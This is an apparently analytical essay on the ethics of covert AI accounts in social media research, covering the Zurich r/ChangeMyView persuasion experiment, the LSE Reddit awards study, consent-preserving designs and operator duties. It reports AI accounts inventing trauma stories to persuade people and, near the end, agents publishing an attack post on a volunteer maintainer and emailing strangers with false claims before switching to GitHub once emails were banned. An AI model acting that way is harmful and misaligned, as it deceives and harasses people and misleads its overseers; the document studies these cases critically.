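The project went to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it was one of four studies in the application and the only one that involved AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

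The researchers didn't tell participants about the experiment while it was running, and they broke the forum's rules. They could do this because the committee's opinions weren't binding. An American committee under the Common Rule could have refused to waive consent and stopped the study. The researchers nonetheless wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved their study. The plan may also have changed after the review. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the approval covered arguments based on values, and that the study then went beyond those.

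It is unclear whose study it was. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it while it ran. By this account, the university's responsibility ended before the experiment began. That is hard to reconcile with the formal warning that the university's ethics commission reported giving the principal investigator. Because of this confusion, Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, who was concerned about the profiling, first had to find out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

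### The complaint and what followed

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the community about the experiment and published the names of the accounts. According to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, the moderators wanted the university to stop publication of the research, discipline the researchers and apologise publicly.

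Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* includes the university's response, which the moderators quoted. The university reported the warning and rejected the request to stop publication, saying that doing so was outside its powers and would be disproportionate. It argued that the project had yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". It is difficult to see how anybody could have known that, since the researchers couldn't tell which readers of the rape survivor's story had been raped and didn't ask anyone afterwards how the comments had affected them.

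Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, refined the tools it uses to detect similar activity.

The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before experiments on them. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the internal investigation ended, and Jaidka and Ahmed still described the researchers as unknown in 2026. Copies of the abstract still circulate, so people can repeat the 18% figure, but because the study was not published, outsiders don't have the data to check it.

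### Who was wronged?

The posters had the most direct complaint. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that also lists among those harmed the marginalised groups whom the accounts impersonated, the forum, and other researchers, who depend on public trust. The harm to the forum may last longest. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A forum for changing minds needs members to take seriously what strangers say about their lives, and some may now discount a genuine survivor's story because an invented one appeared there.

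One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. But the moderators wouldn't accept active manipulation of their members. They also mentioned that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

The Zurich team faced a familiar problem. Fiesler, Vitak and Zimmer (2025) discuss the case in *The Ethics of Consent*, which appeared in a publication of SIGCHI, a professional body for researchers in human-computer interaction that has had a research ethics committee since 2016. They point out that the field had already examined research without explicit consent, bots as confederates, debriefing after large experiments, and the ethics of studying Reddit in particular. Fiesler had been blunter on Bluesky, where she called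 the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". That seems too strong when the experiment is compared with the medical scandals that led to modern research rules, but she was right to reject the description "low risk".

### The researchers' defence

The researchers had a serious case for running the experiment. Anyone who wants to manipulate a forum can secretly run accounts like theirs, and in 2024 there was little evidence from real discussions about how well this would work. People on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their views, so the accounts weren't pushing opinions on people who didn't want to hear them. The researchers checked the accounts' comments and argued, in a Reddit comment quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, that none of them "advocate for harmful positions". They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments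 but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They also told the moderators about the experiment themselves, though they could have kept it secret.

The researchers also reported that nobody on the forum ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. A survey could not have shown this, and moderators and platforms have good reason to want to know it.

The posters had asked people for arguments, on a forum that banned AI comments. The AI accounts deceived them further by inventing life stories. Someone who asks whether society neglects male victims will treat a survivor's story as evidence and can't check it, so an invented one can mislead them badly even if it advocates nothing harmful.

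The subject is worth studying, but its importance doesn't justify every part of the study's design. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of a study about covert AI, but it doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim a trauma or why the team had to guess posters' ethnicity from their old comments. They could have dropped both and still learned whether people noticed the AI and whether its arguments earned deltas. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in another Swiss canton, told Swissinfo that the scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics". The first remark is a little harsh, but a weak design does make deception harder to justify, because less is learned from deceiving people.

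### A dollar and a kind word

The LSE experiment ran from April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, to January 2026. Oda and colleagues wanted to know whether people respond differently to encouragement from a human than from a bot, and whether the stated reason for the encouragement matters. Their accounts gave Reddit awards, small badges that appear below a post or comment and cost $1 each.

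The team chose 12 large forums on subjects such as household tips, careers, books and science. Every half hour, software looked for recent contributions by fairly inexperienced users that had few votes and comments. A word list and then GPT-4 screened out sensitive topics such as trauma, illness and bereavement. The software assigned each remaining contribution to one of nine conditions, and the team ended up with 2,442 observations, between 263 and 275 per condition.

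In the control condition, the software monitored users but gave no awards. In the other eight conditions, it gave an award from either an apparent human or a declared bot, for one of four reasons. The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said they had won a lottery. Messages from the apparent human opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger". Its profile described "a longtime fan and lurker" who had created the account to give awards.

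The same software ran both kinds of account. Reddit had stopped letting outside programs give awards through its API, so the team used Selenium, a tool that controls a web browser, to give them through the website. The lottery message was the closest to the truth. The software picked compliments at random, so a woman congratulated on her clear reasoning might have written something muddled.

### What the awards did

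The awards had very little effect. In the 12 hours after an award, none of the eight groups of recipients wrote significantly more than the control group. People who won the bot's "lottery" wrote less, and in a less positive tone. People praised for their morals by an apparently human account received more votes on their contributions.

Even these few effects may be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust for the number of comparisons, but they reported unadjusted results after finding so few effects. A simple adjustment for comparing eight treatments with the control on a single measure requires a p-value below about 0.006, and the smallest they report for any such comparison is 0.009. They acknowledge that the moral-praise effect disappears under a stricter test.

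An earlier Reddit experiment found that anonymous awards encourage people to contribute. It had about three times as many people in each condition as Oda and colleagues had, so they may have missed a small effect. Reddit has also overhauled its awards since the earlier experiment, and people may no longer value them.

The clearest result came from private messages. Many recipients wrote back, usually to say thank you, and they were significantly more likely to do so if the award seemed to come from a human. They also thanked the apparent human less often for a lottery prize than for praise of their logic or morals. These findings support the researchers' view that automated accounts need clear labels. They also show a harm of the deception, since some people took the trouble to thank a stranger who didn't exist for a compliment nobody had meant.

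Oda and colleagues had approval from LSE's ethics reviewers and had registered their hypotheses in advance, but they write that they are "deeply aware" of having used "a mild form of deception" without informed consent. They decided against collecting more data because the awards weren't benefiting anyone. They also dropped a plan to have GPT-4 post a public comment with each award, partly because they feared it would annoy people.

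The researchers' plan for debriefing is weaker. They considered private messages unworkable because recipients probably wouldn't remember the award. Instead, they promised to post a description of the experiment and a list of the accounts on r/all when the paper came out. That page gathers popular posts from across Reddit, so few recipients would see the notice unless it attracted a lot of votes. People given awards in April 2025 would also have waited at least nine months for it. For recipients who had sent thanks, the researchers could have replied in the same conversation, where the original message would have reminded them of the award.

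### How the two experiments compare

| | Zurich | LSE |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | False testimony about rape and abuse, and guesses about posters' ethnicity and politics | A small award and a kind sentence, after screening for sensitive topics |
| Deception | All accounts posed as people, many with invented lives | Half of the awards came from apparent humans, and the compliments were random |
| Consent | None, although the ethics committee had advised informing people as much as possible | None, with ethical approval |
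| Rules broken | The forum's ban on AI comments and Reddit's user agreement | Probably Reddit's limits on automation, since a script operated the website |
| Knowledge gained | Users didn't notice the AI; its persuasiveness is hard to compare with people's | Awards had little effect; people replied more to apparent humans |

The LSE experiment was much better than the Zurich one. Its designers considered who might get hurt and avoided them, and at worst, most recipients briefly felt misplaced gratitude. The Zurich team worked on a forum where people discuss rape and racism, and used false stories about both to win arguments.

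The two experiments differ less on privacy than the table suggests. The Zurich software read a poster's last 100 contributions, and only in one condition. The LSE team downloaded each award recipient's complete activity history, the discussions she later joined, and any private messages she sent to the team's accounts. The team used this data mostly to count words, votes and replies, and didn't try to infer anybody's ethnicity. Still, a person who writes a private thank-you note doesn't expect it to end up in a research database, and the discussions included comments by people who had never received an award.

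Neither team seems to have had permission from the forums' moderators. The Zurich team wrote to them only afterwards. Oda and colleagues' ethics statement covers consent, automation and deception, but it doesn't mention asking the moderators of the 12 forums or Reddit itself. Half a year into their experiment, Reddit "shadow banned" two of their accounts that appeared human, hiding the accounts' activity from other users without telling the operator. Their other accounts continued undisturbed. Reddit hadn't yet introduced its labels for automated accounts, so only the declared bot's name and profile identified it as a bot.

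### Does mild content make a covert account acceptable?

A covert account does less harm when its intervention is small. The small size can also help justify not asking for consent, since the request could be more of a nuisance than a one-dollar award. Someone who gets an award from a declared bot knows that software sent it and can ignore it, but she doesn't know that researchers are recording what she does next. An ethics committee could reasonably waive consent for that half of the LSE experiment if the team collected less data and had a workable way of telling people afterwards.

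The accounts that posed as human are harder to defend. A low risk of harm is a better excuse for not asking people's permission than for lying to them. The lie was also unnecessary, because the researchers could have used a real human for the comparison with a bot. These accounts gave roughly 1,080 awards in about nine months, or four a day, so a research assistant could have given them herself and read the replies. She would have had to give only compliments she meant, which would have complicated the random assignment of reasons, but the researchers could still have compared a human with a bot.

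The strongest argument for letting undisclosed scripts give awards is plausible for a single award but less so as a general policy. On this argument, having a person give the award costs money and benefits nobody, since the recipient gets the same badge and sentence either way and is no worse off if she never finds out. But any research group, company or campaign could reason the same way about its own harmless accounts, and users can't tell those from the rest. Once users learn that friendly strangers on Reddit are often scripts, it makes sense for them to stop writing back, and a newcomer who gets a real compliment on her first post may never answer the person who sent it.

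An account's mild messages are also a poor guide to what it will post later, particularly when a language model writes them. The LSE researchers wrote all eight of their messages themselves. The Zurich team had a researcher check a model's comments for harm, yet the survivor's story still got through. An agent that writes its own compliments might tell a grieving man that it lost its father too. If the account is labelled as automated, he can see that this is nonsense, but without a label he has reason to believe it.

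## Can an experiment keep its controls and still treat other users fairly?

An experiment can usually keep random assignment, the control that matters most, and still treat people fairly. It will lose something else, typically the chance to see how people act when they don't know about the experiment. How much that matters depends on the question. The university can use volunteers to test whether curt answers put commuters off, but it can't test whether anyone in Saltmouth would notice a covert agent if it announces the agent first.

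### Why researchers want covert accounts

People may act differently when they know that researchers are watching. A volunteer who suspects that Harbour Study Bot is testing her patience may answer rudeness with unusual politeness. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, a comparison of ways to experiment on social media, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note that experiments on live networks reduce this risk when users don't know about them.

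Labelling an account as a bot changes what the experiment measures. In the LSE experiment, people replied more often to an apparent human than to a declared bot, so a study of labelled accounts measures how people treat software. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends telling participants that they will be chatting with a language model, but it cites Bail's warning that participants' attitudes to AI may then affect their reactions more than the conversation does.

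Leaving the label off also affects the result, because the experiment then measures how people treat an account they believe is a person. That comparison suits a study of deception but not a prediction of how commuters will treat Joan's labelled bot.

Volunteers also differ from other users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,386 consenting social media users during the 2024 US election, of whom 62% were Democrats or leaned that way and 43% had a college degree. Random assignment allows a fair comparison among volunteers, but the result may not hold for others. Suppose a friendly tone raises the reply rate by 3 percentage points among volunteers and by 1 point among everyone else. If volunteers are 5% of users, the average effect across all users is 1.1 points. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would only make the university's estimate of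 the 3-point effect more precise.

### What secrecy costs the researcher

Covert experiments also have scientific problems, including spillover between users. A commuter who gets a friendly answer from Harbour Study Bot may also read its curt answer to her neighbour, and her next post will reflect both. The university could avoid most of this by making the bot friendly in some forums and curt in others, but people in the same forum tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people per forum and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50 people per forum and a ρ of 0.02, the university would need almost twice as many people.

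Deleted posts can also bias the result, as they may have in the Zurich experiment. If curt answers make sensitive people delete their questions, the curt group is left mostly with people who don't mind rudeness. A team working in secret can't ask anyone why a post was deleted.

Platforms may interfere without knowing that an experiment is under way. Reddit shadow-banned two of the LSE team's "human" accounts, and banning accounts in only one group can distort a comparison. Reddit also changed how it notifies people about awards halfway through the experiment by Oda and colleagues, who couldn't tell whether recipients had seen their awards unless they wrote back.

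Finally, some of the users being studied may be bots. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, members of r/ChangeMyView asked after the Zurich experiment how the researchers could know they were interacting with humans. Suppose a tenth of the accounts in each of the university's groups are bots that never answer. A true rise in human replies from 10% to 13% would then look like a rise from 9% to 11.7%. Bots that answer readily would distort the results more, particularly if they answered one tone more often than another. Recruited volunteers may include bots too, but researchers can at least check who has signed up.

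### The price of asking

Suppose 10% of commuters write back when Harbour Study Bot is curt, and the university wants to detect a rise to 13% when it is friendly. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. That 80% is the study's power. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

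The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power, while *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reply rates. With 0.10 and 0.13, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The university therefore needs about 3,540 people across two groups. If 5% of those it invites agree to take part, it must send 3,540 / 0.05 = 70,800 invitations. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% to 11.5%, takes about 6,680 people per group, or about 267,000 invitations in total.

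Covert studies are appealing largely because they need no invitations, but the calculation doesn't rule out asking people to take part. Nuala's forum has only 2,000 members, so the university couldn't find 3,540 participants there even in secret. On Reddit, the 70,800 people it would need to invite are less than a tenth of one percent of daily users.

The invitations would be a nuisance, however. If each took ten seconds to read, they would use up nearly 200 hours of strangers' time, and sending them as automated mentions on X would break its rules. A notice, an advertisement or a survey panel would bother fewer people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited from two panels of people who had already signed up to take surveys. Of the 5,626 who began the screening, 1,256 completed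 the study, or 22%. At that rate, the university would need about 15,900 people to start. Paying each of the 3,540 who finished $20, as that study did, would cost $70,800. (The match with the number of invitations is a coincidence.)

An ethics committee should treat such figures as an estimate of what one way of recruiting requires. They could support a waiver of consent if every reasonable way of recruiting were impractical and the study met the other conditions. But a low consent rate is a poor reason not to ask. Some of the 95% who didn't consent never saw the invitation, while others saw it and didn't want to take part, and a covert study would enrol them anyway.

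### Realism, control and compliance

Condom-Tibau and colleagues judged seven kinds of social media experiment on nine properties. Three of these matter most to the conflict between validity and fairness. Realism, which they call ecological validity, is how closely the setting, behaviour and people match real life. Control is how well researchers can change the way the platform works, deliver the treatment to the right people and randomise it. Compliance is how well the experiment meets research ethics, the law and platform terms.

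| Approach | Realism | Control | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey showing posts or screenshots | Low | High | High |
| Mock network | Limited | High | High |
| Simulated users | Low | High | High |
| Researchers' accounts on a closed network | High | Low | Low |
| Browser extension | Intermediate | Low | Intermediate |
| Experiment run by the platform | High | High | Limited |
| Altered feed or app on an open network | High | Medium | High |

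The covert accounts in the Zurich and LSE experiments belong in the fourth row. Their rating for control is low because the researchers couldn't stop Reddit from hiding a post or decide who would see it, even though they chose every word or message.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements about broad families of methods, and a particular study can do better or worse. They reflect the experimenter's point of view and deliberately leave out participants' burden and welfare. A high rating for compliance therefore doesn't establish that a study treats people well; simulations, for example, get one because they involve no people.

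### Old posts, mock networks and simulated people

Researchers can test an AI's arguments without posting them. OpenAI had its models answer old posts from r/ChangeMyView, and recruited raters judged how persuasive these answers were compared with the ones people had given. In results published in December 2024, GPT-4o, o1 and two related models had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human answer. OpenAI's threshold for superhuman persuasion was 95%, and it saw no clear sign of it. Those models are old now, but the method is quick enough to repeat for each new one. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, for example, describes human tests of persuasion on a near-final version of that model.

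This method can't measure whether an argument changes the mind of the person who needed convincing. A rater with no stake in Saltmouth may admire a case for higher harbour fees that would infuriate a boat owner. The method also can't show whether the boat owner would have noticed the AI or replied. The people who wrote the archived posts didn't agree to the test either, but it didn't interfere with their discussion.

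Screenshots work similarly for questions about layout. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) used saved images of Reddit's popular page to study how a post's position and popularity figures affect the way people perceive it. With screenshots, researchers can show everyone the same posts but can't see what people would have clicked next.

A mock network, like the test site in La Gatta and colleagues' analysis, lets people reply. Researchers can also check whether each account accused of being a bot really is one, which is rarely possible on Reddit. But Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, point out that a participant's real friends can't see what she does on such a site, so she risks no embarrassment. A mock network is therefore a poor way to test whether Joan's neighbours would publicly contradict Old Pete.

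Simulated users remove the need for consent. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite, among other examples, a 2023 study by Petter Törnberg and colleagues that used language models as the users of an imitation social network to compare ways of ranking news feeds. Such a simulation can include thousands of users and run again with one rule changed. It can't measure how real people react, because the simulated users do whatever the model and its instructions make likely. Researchers can better use it to test an account before launch, so that if Harbour Study Bot insults a simulated widow, the university can fix the problem before the bot talks to real people.

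### Changing only a volunteer's screen

A browser extension can change what a consenting person sees on a real network without changing what anyone else sees. Piccardi and colleagues used one to study whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. Jeffrey Hancock, one of those colleagues, had also worked on Facebook's emotional contagion experiment.

1. A volunteer agreed to take part, installed the extension and used X normally for three days.
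2. Each time she loaded X's recommended feed over the next week, the extension sent the latest batch of posts, typically 35, to the researchers' server.
3. One model picked out the political posts. Another, GPT-3.5, checked each of them for eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.
4. For some volunteers, the server moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it inserted extra ones that X had recommended to other participants. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.
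5. All volunteers rated their feelings towards the opposing party before and after the experiment.

Volunteers who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder than theirs. The volunteers had received only essential information about the study's purpose, and 74.2% said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. People can evidently agree to an experiment without knowing which treatment they are getting, so asking for consent needn't invalidate the comparison between groups.

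Volunteers who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling. Unlike Facebook's users in 2012, they could refuse or leave, and they were paid. That answers the complaint well if they knew beforehand that the changes might upset them.

The experiment covered only Americans who supported one of the two main parties, used X on a computer and had at least 5% political content in their feeds. It can't show what would happen if X changed everyone's feed, since politicians and other users might then write different posts. It also doesn't completely isolate bystanders, because a volunteer who is angrier than usual may still snap at a stranger, and the extension sends other people's posts to the researchers.

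Stray and colleagues extended this approach to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, and tested five ways of ranking or adding posts. They found a reduction in political hostility of 0.027 standard deviations, so experiments on consenting users can detect very small effects. But of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and only 3,739 responded to the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups, which supports the comparison between them, but those who stayed may still not be typical of social media users.

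Neither team needed the platforms' cooperation, and *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing the same. But a volunteer's consent doesn't bind the platform, and Facebook disabled the New York University researchers' accounts.

To compare curt and friendly answers, the university would need to control what posts say, which reranking can't do. Mao and colleagues built an extension, Outer Limits, that does this. When a volunteer opens a chosen page on the old version of Reddit, the extension replaces the post and comments with text the researchers have prepared. The rest of the page stays the same. If she votes or comments, the page seems to respond normally, but the extension sends her action to the study's server instead of Reddit.

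The researchers tested whether people could tell that posts had been altered. Of 219 participants, some saw two real posts from r/funny and others saw altered versions. Some people in each group were warned that the content might have changed. Neither the alterations nor the warnings significantly affected how unusual the pages seemed. The results ruled out average differences of half a standard deviation or more, but the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data, and they tested only two joke posts, a small sample of Reddit.

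With a tool like this, the university could show one volunteer a Saltmouth discussion with a curt bot and another volunteer the same discussion with a friendly bot. No other member would see either version. The university should also avoid putting invented words under a real member's name. The university could measure what the volunteers write back, but not whether their replies start a quarrel or drive someone out of the forum.

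Some deception remains, because the volunteers think real people will read their comments. A volunteer who spends twenty minutes comforting a fictional widow has reason to be annoyed. Mao and colleagues addressed this with ethical review and a full debriefing. Debriefing is much easier here than on an open network because the researchers know exactly whom they deceived.

### Working through the platform

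Bluesky lets anyone build parts of the network, such as custom feeds, which are programs that choose and order posts for the users who subscribe to them. The university could offer a Saltmouth feed, obtain consent when people subscribe, and randomly assign them to different versions. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cite a 2026 study by William Brady and colleagues that tested, during a national election, whether redesigned feeds could correct people's mistaken beliefs about what others think.

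A feed controls what subscribers see but not who writes to them, so researchers can't use it to measure how people respond to an unexpected reply from an agent. Subscribers can also switch back to an ordinary feed at any time, and the results may not apply to people on Facebook. For more control, researchers can build their own version of the Bluesky app. Condom-Tibau and colleagues sketch a study of warning labels in which such an app only simulates reposts of misinformation and hides participants' new posts from outsiders. This protects people who haven't consented, but it removes the real audience that made Bluesky attractive.

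A partnership with a platform offers the most control over a large network. Before the 2020 US election, Meta and academics ran experiments that gave consenting users, for example, a chronological feed or one without reshared posts. Those changes had no detectable effect on polarisation. Outside researchers can propose changes, but the company has to approve them and its staff carry them out, so questions the company would rather not answer may go unstudied. A partnership doesn't guarantee consent either, as Facebook's 2012 experiment showed.

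### One label for every account

The university could label all its accounts as automated and vary only their tone. Both groups of users would see the same label, so any difference between them must come from the tone or from chance. The result would apply to labelled bots, which are the kind an honest operator like Joan wants to know about.

The main drawback of a label is that fewer people may respond. In the LSE experiment, replies to the declared bot were too rare for the researchers to compare its four reasons for giving an award. If a label cut the university's reply rates from 10% and 13% to 4% and 5.2%, the relative difference would be the same, but the university would need about 4,770 people per group to detect it, up from 1,770.

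If the university wants to compare people with agents, it can use the same ambiguous label for both. Research assistants would run some accounts and agents would run the rest, all under the notice "This account is part of a university study. A person or a program may be writing." Volunteers would know what they were agreeing to but not whether they were talking to a person or an agent, and the label couldn't favour either group. The design can't measure how people treat an account they assume is human. It also wouldn't work on X, which requires a plain "Automated" label on the agents.

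### Permission before, explanation after

Moderators can give permission in advance without revealing exactly when an experiment will run. Nuala might announce that the university will run agents on the forum for one week between March and June, describe the limits she has agreed to and tell members how to opt out. Jaidka and Ahmed propose that future guidelines include such consultation and ban researchers from impersonating identities in places meant for deliberation.

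People may behave differently for a few days after the announcement. If several forums take part, the university can pick each forum's week at random and check whether the results depend on how long ago members heard the announcement. Since Nuala can't consent for the members, this design is suitable only if the agents are labelled or a committee has properly waived individual consent.

Users could also give general consent to studies that nobody has designed yet. Condom-Tibau and colleagues imagine a research version of the Bluesky app whose users agree to take part in several studies over time. Researchers wouldn't have to recruit 3,540 new people for every question, and users would probably stop thinking about the research after a while. The Common Rule allows "broad consent", but that covers the later use of stored information and biological samples, so it wouldn't authorise an agent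 to argue with people.

General consent is only meaningful if it has clear limits. A volunteer learns almost nothing from "We may run experiments." Researchers could instead tell her that at most one account in twenty will be an undeclared agent, that no agent will discuss illness, bereavement or abuse, and that she can leave at any time. They would have to ask again before exceeding those limits. The agents should also appear only to members of the panel. Members who know that some accounts are undeclared agents may still grow suspicious of everyone. That suspicion is worth measuring, but it makes them less like other users.

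Researchers can also withhold part of the truth and reveal it later. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants knew that they would talk to an AI and give feedback, but not that the study was about how much they would disclose. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) told participants that their chatbot would imitate human behaviour, but kept its conversational strategies secret. The researchers then revealed the strategies in stages during an interview, to hear what participants thought of the chatbot before and after learning the truth. Participants could withdraw their data at the end.

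Letting people withdraw their data can bias the result. Suppose 60 of the 1,770 people in the curt group withdraw after learning what the university did. Of the remaining 1,710, 171 had written back, or 10%. If none of the 60 had written back, the true rate was 9.7%. If all of them had, it was 13.1%, about the same as the friendly group's 13%. The university should report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate both extremes. It could also ask those who withdraw whether it may keep only an anonymous record of whether they replied.

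### When secrecy is the subject

The conflict is hardest to avoid when researchers want to know how covert agents affect people who don't expect them, because labelling the agent removes the condition they are studying.

Participants can consent to a study even when part of it must stay hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied AI systems that secretly tried to steer people's beliefs. The researchers told participants about the procedures and obtained their consent, but hid each system's incentive until the session ended, when they revealed it and explained that the study was about covert influence. They also excluded extreme scenarios such as self-harm. It is easier to study a hidden motive this way than to study accounts that hide that they are AI, because participants can know they are talking to AI without knowing its incentive.

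Suppose the university wants to know whether people would recognise Old Pete as an agent, and whether he could persuade them to oppose the harbour fees. It could recruit volunteers who agree that, at some point in the next two months, an extension may alter some of the discussions they see and some accounts may not be what they seem. Some volunteers would meet Old Pete, some would meet a labelled agent making the same arguments, and the rest would see the forum unchanged. Nobody outside the study would see the conversations with Old Pete. At the end, the researchers would ask all the volunteers whether any account had seemed automated, and then explain the experiment to them.

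The study needs volunteers who see an unchanged forum, because people who expect a trick tend to suspect one even when there is none. If 30% of those who met Old Pete suspected a bot and so did 20% of those who saw the unchanged forum, only the difference of 10 percentage points is evidence that Old Pete himself raised suspicion. The university could also vary how long after sign-up he appeared. If suspicion fell as the delay grew to three weeks and then levelled off, the rate after that point would be a reasonable guess at how often people suspect a bot once they have stopped thinking about the study.

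It would still be a guess, because people who have never had a warning might be even less suspicious. Researchers also can't use this design to learn how covert agents affect a whole community, such as whether members stop confiding in one another after months with the agents present. They can learn something about this from accounts that platforms have already caught, without deceiving anyone new. But the agents that get caught are probably the clumsier ones, and nobody assigned their targets at random.

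A covert test on people who haven't consented may still be defensible if it is very mild. An ethics committee might allow an unlabelled account to answer questions about ferry times for a week, to see whether anyone asks if it is a bot. The account would have to answer accurately and admit to being a bot if asked, Nuala would have to agree, and the researchers would need a way to reach everyone who had dealt with it. They would also need the platform's permission, or a network whose rules allow such an account. This is close to the mildest test that could still teach researchers something about covert agents.

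No similar fix works for a test of whether a bot posing as an abuse survivor wins more arguments than an honest bot. Researchers can run that test on volunteers who have agreed to be deceived about painful subjects, but the results may not hold for everyone else. Operators who don't care about consent can run it on unsuspecting users and keep the results to themselves, so they may know more about how well the deception works than the researchers trying to protect people from them. Platforms could reduce that advantage by giving researchers the records of the covert accounts they catch.

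## What must an operator do while an agent is running?

An operator must stop an agent before it does irreversible harm to a stranger. This duty is awkward in projects that release an agent to see what it does unaided, because stepping in means the result no longer shows how the agent behaves alone. But if the operator doesn't step in, people who have never heard of the project bear the consequences.

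### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he turned down a small code improvement from an account called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the team had set this task aside for beginners. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, and the agent responded by publishing a roughly 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. The post named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper, according to the blog AI Weirdness.

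The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes their statement, which describes the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. After complaints, they told the agent to act more professionally, and they left it running for six days after the attack appeared.

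Outsiders can't check this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The operator is responsible in all three cases, but much more to blame if they ordered the attack.

The agent's written instructions told it not to back down when it was right, but also not to be unpleasant or leak private information. A general instruction to behave well is evidently a weak safeguard.

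### Thank-you notes nobody wanted

In the AI Village, a project run by the charity Sage, a group of agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue a new goal most weeks. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that he and the other organisers "strongly avoid intervening" because they want to see how the agents act autonomously. The organisers typically send one to four steering messages in a week of 20 running hours.

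On 22 December 2025 Binksmith told the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and said that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes what followed in a summary that was written by a language model and may contain errors. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. They checked carefully that each email had been sent, but paid much less attention to whether the recipients were pleased.

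Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, received one of the emails on Christmas Day. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces it along with Pike's furious public response. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, also received one and replied "Stop."

The email to Pike was signed with the name of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and carried a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. An agent can therefore disclose everything X would ask of it and still be a nuisance. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* points out that more than four decades earlier Pike had designed a program that posted to an online singles group, and that many readers took it for a person. That makes him a slightly awkward critic, but it doesn't answer his complaint or van Rossum's.

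The organisers had already had a warning. In November 2025, *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) described how agents in the Village had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained false statements. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had declined to use a tool the agents built, but in later emails the agents described this refusal as "validated and deploying globally". After the Christmas emails, Binksmith conceded that the organisers should probably have acted during the earlier campaign.

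On 26 December he banned unsolicited emails. The agents then began preparing unsolicited contributions and comments on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, so he banned those too. An agent in the Village must now request approval before contacting a real person or posting on a site meant for people. The organisers approve a request only if the message should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still reply freely to people who wrote first.

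### Tests that reached the public

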